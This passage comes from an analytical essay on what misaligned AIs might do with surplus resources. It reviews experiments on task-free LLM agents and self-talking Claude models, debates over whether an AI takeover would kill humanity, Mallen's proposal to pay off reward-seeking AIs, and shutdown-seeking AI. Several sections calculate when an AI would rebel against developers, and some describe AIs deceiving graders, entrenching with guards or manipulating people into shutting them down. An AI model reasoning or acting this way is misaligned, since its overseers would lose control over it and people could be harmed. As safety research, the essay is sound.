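A goal about inputs need not end in a fixed signal either. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, and in his best-known version a learning agent earns reward for getting better at compressing what it has observed. In simplified notation:

reward = C(*old*, *h*) − C(*new*, *h*)

Here *h* is everything the agent has observed so far, and C is the number of bits its old or new model needs to store those observations. When the agent finds a pattern, it can store the observations in fewer bits, and its reward is the number of bits saved.

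In an example with invented numbers, the household machine needs 50,000 bits to store a year of kitchen observations. It then detects that the owner eats fish every Friday, which lets it store the same year in 48,000 bits. Its reward is the 2,000 bits saved. Detecting the pattern again brings no reward. Neither does watching television static, because the machine can never shorten a record of pure noise. Taping the dial at 10 would bring a small reward at first, while the machine learned that each night's reading matches the last, and then none.

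For a fixed set of observations, the rewards add up to the original length minus the latest one, because each step starts from the length reached in the previous step. In the example they cannot total more than 50,000. The machine therefore keeps needing new observations with patterns it has not yet found. Telescopes and laboratories would help, and some of the patterns may lie in mathematics, so part of a surplus could go to pure calculation. Like Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, this machine would benefit greatly from more energy but gain little from a delusion box.

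If the reward counted only gains, the machine could cheat by forgetting about the fish and rediscovering it every night for another 2,000 bits. Under the formula above, forgetting loses exactly what rediscovering earns. Even then, curiosity prevents wireheading only if the agent values the progress itself and not the reward number.

### Language models without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built an agent that keeps running without a task. It uses ReAct, a common design in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools. An ordinary ReAct agent stops when it finishes its task, but Szeider's immediately starts another cycle, with its last output as a private note to itself. Its only tools let it store and search memories and message a human operator, who replies but does not normally start a conversation. Szeider ran six models three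 times each, with ten cycles per run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Built projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

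One o3 agent began with ant colonies and proposed a "negative pheromone" that would repel simulated ants from bad routes. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a Python program to test the idea. It had no way to run the program, so it traced the code in its reasoning and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It opened its stored description of itself instead, and decided to predict only broad types of action in future. An Opus agent went from the Ship of Theseus (is a ship still the same ship once its owners have replaced every plank?) through Gödel's theorems and chaos theory to the idea that finite time gives things meaning.

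Each model was run only three times, and the runs were not quite independent because Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, so a model at a low setting tends to begin similarly each time. Temperature can't fully explain how much the runs varied, though, because Grok varied the most and its setting was 0.

No agent asked for more abilities, tried to keep running after its session, or complained about its limits. They had no means of buying computing power or copying themselves, so their failure to do either tells us nothing about whether they wanted to. But they could have asked the operator for more, and the fact that they didn't is some evidence against a strong wish to grow.

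In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which could read and write files and had to set itself a task before each run. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that recognise perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in training data. The agent sometimes repeated a task because it had not recorded doing it. It explored the files around it only when its instructions encouraged it to, and then often kept rereading the same ones. An agent that valued progress in compression would have had little reason to keep writing programs about square numbers, because it would have learned little from them after the first.

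### Two copies of a model in conversation

Anthropic has tried removing both the task and the human by letting two instances of a model talk to each other. It described the results for Claude Opus 4 in the model's May 2025 system card, a report it publishes with each new model. The conversations began with instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of them, the two instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, they used the word "consciousness" about 96 times per conversation.

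By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji (one conversation had 2,725 spiral emoji) and blank messages that stood for silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reports that it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way. An attractor is a state that a process drifts towards from many starting points. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which it did have a task or role.

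Two copies can drift this way without either having a goal or preferring where the conversation ends up. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that tiny biases accumulate because each copy responds to what the other has just written. Suppose spiritual talk starts with a 2% chance and every turn multiplies its odds by 1.2. The chance is about 7% after seven turns and 83% after 30.

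Another of Anthropic's results supports this explanation. When the two instances could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had talked about consciousness and thanked each other profusely, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. They could have kept talking if they had wanted to reach it.

Later models behave differently. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 such conversations for each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6's conversations mostly ended in exchanges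 of single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's, the ending was a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

Anthropic noticed that all the models lacked direction when they had no outside objective. Some pairs invented a small task at the start, such as a question to explore together, but dropped it within a few turns. Mythos Preview, however, could sustain a project of its own when a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi". After about seven puzzled replies, it usually settled on an activity, often a serial story that ran for 50 to 100 turns. One story had eleven animals living in a land called Hi-topia. The amount of structure a model produces without a task therefore seems to depend a good deal on who or what it is talking to.

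### From activity to preference

None of these agents was as free as an AI with surplus resources would be. Szeider told each agent that it had no task, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. An agent that explored may therefore have been following instructions. The operator's replies also affected the agents' behaviour. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that it was there for unguided exploration. The Opus agent turned from philosophy towards science after the operator challenged one of its comparisons.

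Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for his results is that the models' themes come from their training text. That text includes many programming exercises and stories in which an AI wonders whether it is conscious, so one would expect models to write prime-number checkers and musings on consciousness. The models could still have preferences, since people also get many of their tastes from what they read. Opus 4.1 even showed some sign of a stable tendency, because it philosophised in Szeider's set-up and also favoured consciousness as a topic when it talked to itself. But Anthropic's models lost this tendency within a generation or so, which makes it a poor guide to what a far more capable system would do with surplus resources.

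The runs were also short, and the agents had nothing to divide between competing uses. Szeider capped the length of each response, and ten cycles or 30 turns leave no time for a long project. We therefore can't learn much from these runs about what an AI would do with surplus resources.

In the 30-turn conversations, the models also had to write something at every turn, so what they wrote about may not be what they would pursue by choice. The seven-turn result is better evidence because the models could stop.

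Asking the models what they want is not much better. Szeider gave each of his six models the agents' records as if they were its own and had it rate the experience in them from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a human's). Opus's records received an average of 1.3 from GPT-5 and 8.7 from Gemini. When Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 transcripts of its conversations, it described the blissful state in them as positive and joyous, but this does not show that it steers towards that state. In the critical commentary *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, answers questions about its welfare as if its training had taught it how to answer them.

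### Choices that cost something

In May 2025, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 choose between pairs of tasks, including free ones such as "Do anything you like" and ones that let it do nothing. The model preferred free tasks to prescribed ones and ranked 87% of harmful tasks below doing nothing. It lost little by these choices, since the other task was just something else to write, so they are weaker evidence of its preferences than choices that made it give something up would be.

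Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a stricter test, in which the model had to choose between a change in its own circumstances and being more helpful or less harmful to people. When helpfulness was at stake, it chose the change for itself in 41% of cases, compared with 14–39% for the other models. It almost never chose a change for itself that would cause a person more than a brief annoyance. Its strongest preferences were for information and a voice in decisions about itself. For example, it was much more willing than other models to let a user have a worse answer in exchange for some input into the development of its successor. In separate interviews, Anthropic found little sign that the model wanted to preserve itself.

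Some of this apparent self-interest was a means of helping users. In 68% of the responses that chose the change, the model's reasoning included a possible benefit to users. Excluding those responses lowers the 41% figure to 26%. The trades were hypothetical, so no user received a worse answer.

Researchers could give an agent 100 units of computing time to divide between a task it has agreed to do and anything else it likes, then vary how much task time it loses for each unit spent on something else. If the agent philosophises for 20 units when this takes no time from the task, but stops as soon as it does, it probably has a habit and no strong preference. If it continues when each unit of philosophy uses up three units of task time, and does so under differently worded instructions, a preference is the better explanation. Researchers could also start two copies of the agent on a topic that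 doesn't easily lead to consciousness, such as tax law, and see whether they return to discussing consciousness anyway.

To test whether the agent values thinking for its own sake or because it helps with later work, the researchers would have to convince it that they will delete everything it learns during the free time. They would also have to rule out reward-seeking, since a model might make sacrifices because it believes that graders like an AI with interests of its own. Training copies of the model on opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, would help them do this.

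An AI with a real preference might still use only part of a large surplus. The same experiment could test this by raising the budget from 100 units to 1,000 and then 10,000. If the agent still uses 20 units on philosophy and returns the rest of what the task does not need, its preference is satiable. If it uses more on philosophy with every increase, its preference could give it a reason to want bigger computers.

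## Would the surplus produce anything people value, or leave them a share?

An AI whose preferences have no natural limit will use its surplus to make something, such as philosophy, memory chips or guard robots. People might think well of such a future if its products were worth having for their own sake. They might also accept a poor use of distant galaxies if they could go on living on Earth. An AI could meet one of these conditions without the other, for example by filling the galaxy with happy minds after killing everyone alive today.

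### What a fortress is worth

Suppose the register machine has a whole galaxy's resources and uses them to keep its register at 10, with guards, spare parts and energy reserves to protect it. Another AI with the same resources runs billions of minds, no two alike, who make friends, argue and write songs. Nearly everyone would prefer the second galaxy, but for different reasons. If only conscious experience matters, the value of the first galaxy depends on what its machinery feels, which may be nothing. If it matters that beings get what they want, the first galaxy contains at least one satisfied preference, though satisfying it uses up the whole galaxy. If variety and friendship matter in themselves, the first galaxy would be a poor use of resources even if the machine were blissful.

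Yudkowsky and Soares expect something close to the fortress. In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book, they describe thousands of light years of space in which machinery encloses every star to collect its energy, and nobody takes any joy in it. Their main argument is efficiency. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played without pleasure or pain and would have gained nothing from them. They guess that a superintelligence could likewise run galaxies without consciousness. If so, consciousness will exist in the far future only if something wants it there.

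They know of no reason to expect training to produce an AI that wants it. An AI that started out conscious might even remove its own consciousness if being conscious served none of its goals. If forced to name a figure, they would put the chance that a superintelligence will care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it will care about *happy* experience even lower.

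Chess is weak evidence here, because Deep Blue never had to model itself or decide what to learn next. *Losing the Future* accepts that some deep kind of reflection may be conscious in its most efficient form, but doubts that an AI would need it for most of its matter and energy. That is plausible for physical defences, which don't need to reflect. But even a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources could support a very large number of conscious minds. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a human brain runs on roughly 20. A billionth of the Sun's output could therefore power about 2 × 10¹⁶ minds that each use as much power as a human brain, more than two million for every person now alive.

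Those minds might not have good lives. Animals seem to have evolved pain because it steers behaviour, and an AI that did not mind suffering might give its guards pain for the same reason if that worked well. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the most efficient design would use pleasure and pain, but if they are wrong, the fortress could hold minds that suffer, which would be worse than holding none.

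Even an AI that cared about happiness might fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much as it can forever. Many people would regard that as a tragedy compared with a future of people who care about one another and live full lives. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would disagree, so knowing exactly what the AI was going to build would not fully settle whether the result would be good.

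### Christiano's good successors and Barnett's case for sympathy

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs (those that do not try to do what people want) would still make good use of the universe. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If a future with an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a future with a good successor must be worth at least 0.9.

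Christiano distinguishes whether an AI's suffering matters from whether the AI wants good things, two questions that sympathetic people tend to confuse. We should avoid mistreating a conscious AI, but the long-run future depends mostly on what the AI wants. People who expect to be happy with whatever our AI descendants choose often compare these AIs to children. He thinks comparing them to corporations is just as accurate, and it isn't obvious that an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of profit would be worth anything. He also worries that companies will build AIs that are very good at seeming to deserve sympathy.

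Christiano does think that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His main candidate is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of Earth and then takes over from its makers. If it came from the same range of possible civilisations as ours, the golden rule would be a reason not to deny it control of the world just because it isn't ours. The makers could also test it first, and hand over only to a civilisation that would do the same for others. This is an argument about value more than a practical plan, since nobody can rerun evolution. Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover about 25% of the expected value that people lose by failing to align them, and added that more thought could move his figure to zero or above 90%. He would still much rather build an aligned AI, because that leaves people time to work out what they want.

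In 2024 Matthew Barnett argued for a more sympathetic view. He starts from total utilitarianism, which holds that the best future has the largest sum of well-being or satisfied preferences, whoever has them. On that view it does not matter in itself whether an AI's preferences match ours. A conscious machine might get as much satisfaction from a paperclip as a person gets from a luxury watch. Barnett thinks consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that a computer could also do.

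He also expects that if people kept the universe, most would spend their wealth on themselves and their families, since few people are utilitarians. Many would leave nature untouched where a utilitarian would build something that could hold more happy minds. An unaligned AI that learned its moral concepts from human writing might do no worse. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work is uncertain and may be close to zero. He does not conclude that people alive today should welcome a takeover, since aligned AIs would be much more likely to keep them alive and improve their lives.

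| | Consciousness | Goals that training gives |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Probably unnecessary for efficient thinking | Strange ones, with no particular reason to include happy lives |
| Christiano | Less important for the long run than what the AI wants | As likely to resemble a corporation's as a child's |
| Barnett | Likely in any sufficiently sophisticated mind | Probably fairly close to human ones, because of the training text |

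The register machine is a hard case for Barnett's argument. Its makers wrote its goal in code, so human writing didn't shape it, and a galaxy's worth of guards can only make its one preference, which is already satisfied, slightly more secure. The argument suits an AI that has learned from a lot of human text and picked up many wants of its own. But learning from human text doesn't guarantee such wants. OpenAI's o3 had learned from an enormous amount of it, and reinforcement learning still strengthened its tendency to do whatever it believed its grader liked.

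There is also a general reason to doubt that good experiences will arise as a by-product. An AI with other goals will create them only where they happen to be useful, whereas someone who wants happy minds can design every computer to produce them. A future with some valuable experience may therefore still fall far short of 0.9 on Christiano's scale.

### Why an indifferent AI might not leave people alone

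Even if the AI's use of the stars is worthless, people might hope to keep the Earth. Soares discusses this hope in *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay about an AI that is completely indifferent to people and can use more resources.

An AI could burn the biosphere for energy. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight there. That energy could let the AI launch its space probes a little sooner and so reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of reach. Even if the AI left people alone, they would die if it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, because the Earth would freeze.

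People who had just built one superintelligence could also build a rival to it, and Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take them apart than to watch them forever. He doesn't expect trade to protect them either. Cars replaced horses in most of their work, and the remaining horses are kept largely because some people like them. Similarly, he thinks an AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner would do so unless it liked having people around.

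An AI that cared about people even slightly might make an exception for them, as people do for horses. Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny amount is almost as hard as aligning it completely, if that care has to survive as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its values. He says he does not argue for this in any depth in the essay.

### What would it cost to spare everyone?

Christiano answered that this missing argument is the one that matters, because an AI would give up so little by sparing people. He guesses that killing them would increase its resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from expanding industry slowly enough to keep the Earth habitable, which he thinks would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

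By a rough calculation, a month's delay would lose the AI very little. Suppose it can reach 4 billion galaxies and loses one for every three years it waits. A month's delay then loses 1/36 of a galaxy, or about 7 trillionths of the total. A trillionth of humanity's resources would be about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on respecting gods they don't believe in and on treating fictional characters well. With so little at stake, even a faint preference about people, for or against them, would outweigh the resources lost by waiting.

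He also gives little weight to the danger of a rival superintelligence. He estimates that a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another reader of the essay points out that several AI guards for every person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive.

Christiano still puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50%, while he takes Soares's view to imply something like 99%. He thinks the likeliest cause is a war between AIs. Moving a few days faster could decide which AI wins, so the Earth's resources would be worth grabbing even though the extra speed gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people during a takeover because it needs to carry out threats or cannot control them otherwise.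 Or an AI might have a specific goal that leaves no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. He considers each of these more likely than an AI killing everyone for resources out of pure indifference.

Soares conceded in response that an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something *like* humans. But he thinks it might then build an improved imitation of us and discard the originals, much as people who preserved a wilderness might remove the animal suffering from it. He counts that replacement as killing us. He also does not claim high confidence that humanity would avoid ending up on a spare asteroid, or in a zoo run by aliens who bought us from the AI. He regards this as a side issue compared with losing the rest of the universe.

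Others have ended up closer to Christiano's view. One reader of the exchange first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over. The reader later lowered this to about 20%, with a 40% chance that it would kill more than half. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says a takeover would probably kill a large fraction of humanity, but that literal extinction is unlikely. It calls the topic very speculative and says that revising the expected death toll from 90% to 25% probably shouldn't change what anyone does about the risk.

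Soares has the better argument about an AI that does not care about people at all. If it places no value on their survival, even a trillionth more resources is a reason, however small, to kill them. Christiano replies that real AIs will probably have messy preferences that include people somewhere. This is a good reply for systems trained on human writing, but it does not apply to a machine whose only goal concerns the number in a register, because its makers included nothing about people in that goal.

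### How the shape of the goal changes the price

Suppose an AI values people's survival at *w* and gives up *c* by sparing them, both measured as fractions of the most it could gain from everything else. It spares them if *w* is greater than *c*. The size of *c* depends on what kind of goal the AI has.

For an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, *c* is the share of its resources that it gives up, about 7 × 10⁻¹² in the example with the galaxies. The register machine has little use for those resources, because further protection adds little once its input is fairly safe. But it could lose a lot from interference. If people left to themselves had a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching the register, *c* would be 10⁻⁶, more than a hundred thousand times higher. The machine could then lower *c* by using some of its resources for guards, who would keep people harmless without killing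 them, though people would not be free.

An AI with a satiable goal, one that a modest amount of resources satisfies, could leave people a share. If it wants a single cup of tea, and stops caring once it has had the tea, it gains nothing by taking the Earth.

| Goal | Why people are in the way | What would lead the AI to spare them |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit | They occupy matter and energy it could use | Caring about them slightly |
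| Protecting an input | They might cut the wire or build a rival | Caring about them by more than the risk that remains with guards in place |
| Satiable | They might withhold what it wants | Getting what it wants, and having no later need of it |

The last entry is harder to satisfy than its cap of 10 suggests, because a machine that wants a reading of 10 every future evening always has a reason to keep protecting it. Any plan that relies on an AI being content has to deal with this.

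### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

Mallen proposes such a plan in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). An AI that wants a high score wants something developers can easily provide. If they make it earn the score, however, it may find that deceiving them is the easiest way to get it. Mallen suggests that developers simply give it the score unless they catch it undermining their control.

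He compares the desire for reward to hunger. A hungry dog obeys for treats while the trainer is watching, but is much less helpful when it is out of sight and someone has spilled a bag of food. AI safety research resembles the second situation, since people often can't tell whether an AI has done it well. An AI that already has its reward might concentrate on the work itself, if it also has some wish to help.

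In Cotra's story, punishment makes Alex more patient instead of more honest. In Mallen's retelling, the developers compensate Alex by computing a training update with a reward of 1 after every task, but they never deploy the updated copy. This would satisfy an Alex that wants its behaviour reinforced but doesn't care which copy people use. Alex also gets a small bonus for good work, and it loses everything if the developers catch it subverting them. Mallen estimates that computing such updates for all of an AI's output would add about 70% to the cost of running it.

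To find out how large the payment *S* has to be, developers would offer the AI real choices on real tasks. They first fix a neutral outcome for an AI they catch misbehaving, such as the average reward from its last 10,000 training steps. They then choose a fraction *q*, say 0.99, and look for the payment that makes the AI indifferent between

- *S* for certain, perhaps with a bonus for doing the task well, and
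- a chance *q* of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.

If the AI values the best cheap thing at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0, the right payment is worth 0.99, not counting the bonus. Developers would repeat this across many kinds of task, because an AI may want different things when it chats and when it writes code. If no fixed payment is ever good enough, they can offer a lottery for the best thing, which a cooperative AI wins with probability *q* + (1 − *q*) × its score on the task.

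The gamble represents a rebellion, which might get the AI what it wants or leave it with nothing. An AI whose preferences all take few resources to satisfy should not rebel unless its chance of success is higher than *q* times its confidence that the developers will pay. If *q* is 0.99, that threshold is 99% for an AI that is completely confident and about 59% for one that is 60% confident.

### Where satiation fails

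The calculation no longer holds if the AI also has preferences that developers can't easily satisfy. Mallen lists wanting to do harm directly, wanting to influence the copies that do a company's most important work, and wanting particular outcomes far away or far in the future. Satisfying only the other preferences of an AI like this could make things worse. If nine-tenths of its motivation is for reward and one-tenth is for power, and developers satisfy its desire for reward, it may act almost entirely for power. It would still be unusually careful to avoid getting caught, because it could lose the reward.

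Satiation also fails with an AI that is nearly certain to win. Mallen says it won't restrain AIs vastly more powerful than humanity. A weaker AI might rebel too, if it overestimated its chances or didn't believe the promise of payment. It would have reason to doubt that promise, since developers control much of what an AI sees and can plant false memories of past payments.

An AI with a guaranteed reward may also stop trying after its code fails for the tenth time. Developers could retrain it to work harder, but the training might also teach it to want more reward than they are giving it. Mallen suggests testing for this before relying on the method.

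Finding out what an AI wants is probably the biggest obstacle for now. In a version of the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, Mallen offered it a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for doing the task well, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one trial it reluctantly took the donation. In the other it denied having preferences of this kind and did the task without choosing. Two trials are very weak evidence, and a mistake in the first made the donation at least as good as the gamble.

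### Would one payment be enough?

An AI may want a guarantee that the payments will never stop, which no company can give. This isn't a problem if the AI cares only about its reward for the present task, because once it has the reward there is nothing left to guarantee, and the next task starts a new bargain. Mallen's experiments assume roughly this kind of preference. The experiments would not work on an AI that wants developers to store its weights permanently, since developers cannot honestly give a different answer each time they repeat that offer.

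The problem is serious for an AI that adds up its payments over a long future. Suppose it values every year's payment equally and expects a 1% chance each year that the developers will stop paying for good. Over 100 years it expects about 63 years' worth of payments. If a successful rebellion would secure all 100 and a failed one nothing, rebelling has the higher expected payoff once its chance of success passes 63%. Over 1,000 years the AI expects only about 99 years' worth, so a 10% chance of success is enough, even though the developers are just as reliable.

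Discounting can fix this. One reader of Mallen's proposal suggested training an AI to want a tungsten cube to stand on the desk of Anthropic's chief executive, and to discount the future so steeply that half the total value comes in the first three years. With the same 1% annual risk, the developers' promise is worth about 96% of a permanent guarantee, so the AI would need a 96% chance of success before it rebelled. Developers would then have to train in both the desire for the cube and the steep discounting, and make sure that neither changed later. As a reason to prefer reward to the cube, the reader said that AIs will crave reward anyway.

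### An AI that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI one final goal, to shut down, which seems to need no continuing supply of resources. The AI's makers put the shutdown button out of its reach, for instance in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and give it access once it has done enough work. If the AI learns to hack, it will break into the safe and shut itself down, which also warns the makers that it has become dangerous.

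The goal of shutting down is fairly easy to specify. An AI can monitor its own computing, so its makers could define shutdown as computing that falls below some threshold. In training, they could reward the AI whenever it presses a button that stops it. But the AI might learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and disconnect the button's wire so that it could keep pressing.

Goldstein and Robinson call what the register machine does with its guards "entrenchment". An agent entrenches if it maximises expected utility, never becomes completely certain of anything that could have been otherwise, and cares only about reaching its goal. Bostrom's agent, which kept checking its 32 paperclips, is an example. An agent that has shut down can't entrench, because it no longer exists to act. It also can't worry that it only *seems* to have shut down, because an agent that is still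 thinking knows it is still running.

This only partly answers the demand for a permanent guarantee, because the outcome depends on what happens after the AI shuts down. An AI that wants to shut down temporarily and pursue another goal later might set up defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off. Goldstein and Robinson expect an AI that wants a permanent shutdown to have less reason to entrench itself. They acknowledge that it might disempower people first if it feared it would not get a second attempt, but argue that this would be less reliable than simply trying to shut down.

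That answer depends on whether the AI expects anyone to turn it back on. Suppose an attempt to overpower its makers first has a 60% chance of success. Success would ensure that it stays off, while failure would leave it running under guard. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that they will restart it, pressing the button now gives it a 95% chance of staying off, so it presses. If it thinks the chance of a restart is 90%, pressing gives it only a 10% chance of staying off, so it should fight. The makers of a useful machine would have good reason to restart it.

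The danger is greater if the AI regards every copy and similar version as itself. Goldstein and Robinson note that it might then try to destroy the whole world to make sure that all of them stay off. They also reply to several objections that a failed design shuts down safely and its makers then try again with a new version. But an AI that counted the new version as itself would have a reason to stop them from trying again.

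A better-known objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off. For example, an AI meant to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones until somebody shuts it down. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, which cuts the AI's computing power until it can barely act but is still running. Doing its work would then get it fully shut down sooner than misbehaving would. People could also safely give in to its threats by shutting it down, whereas giving in to an AI that wants the Earth would not be safe.

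The makers could avoid the restart problem by making the goal end sooner. The household machine might want only that the processors it is running on stop before midnight, and not care what happens afterwards. It would then have no reason to disable the people who will switch it on tomorrow but, like any machine whose goal ends at midnight, no reason to switch off helpers it had built either.
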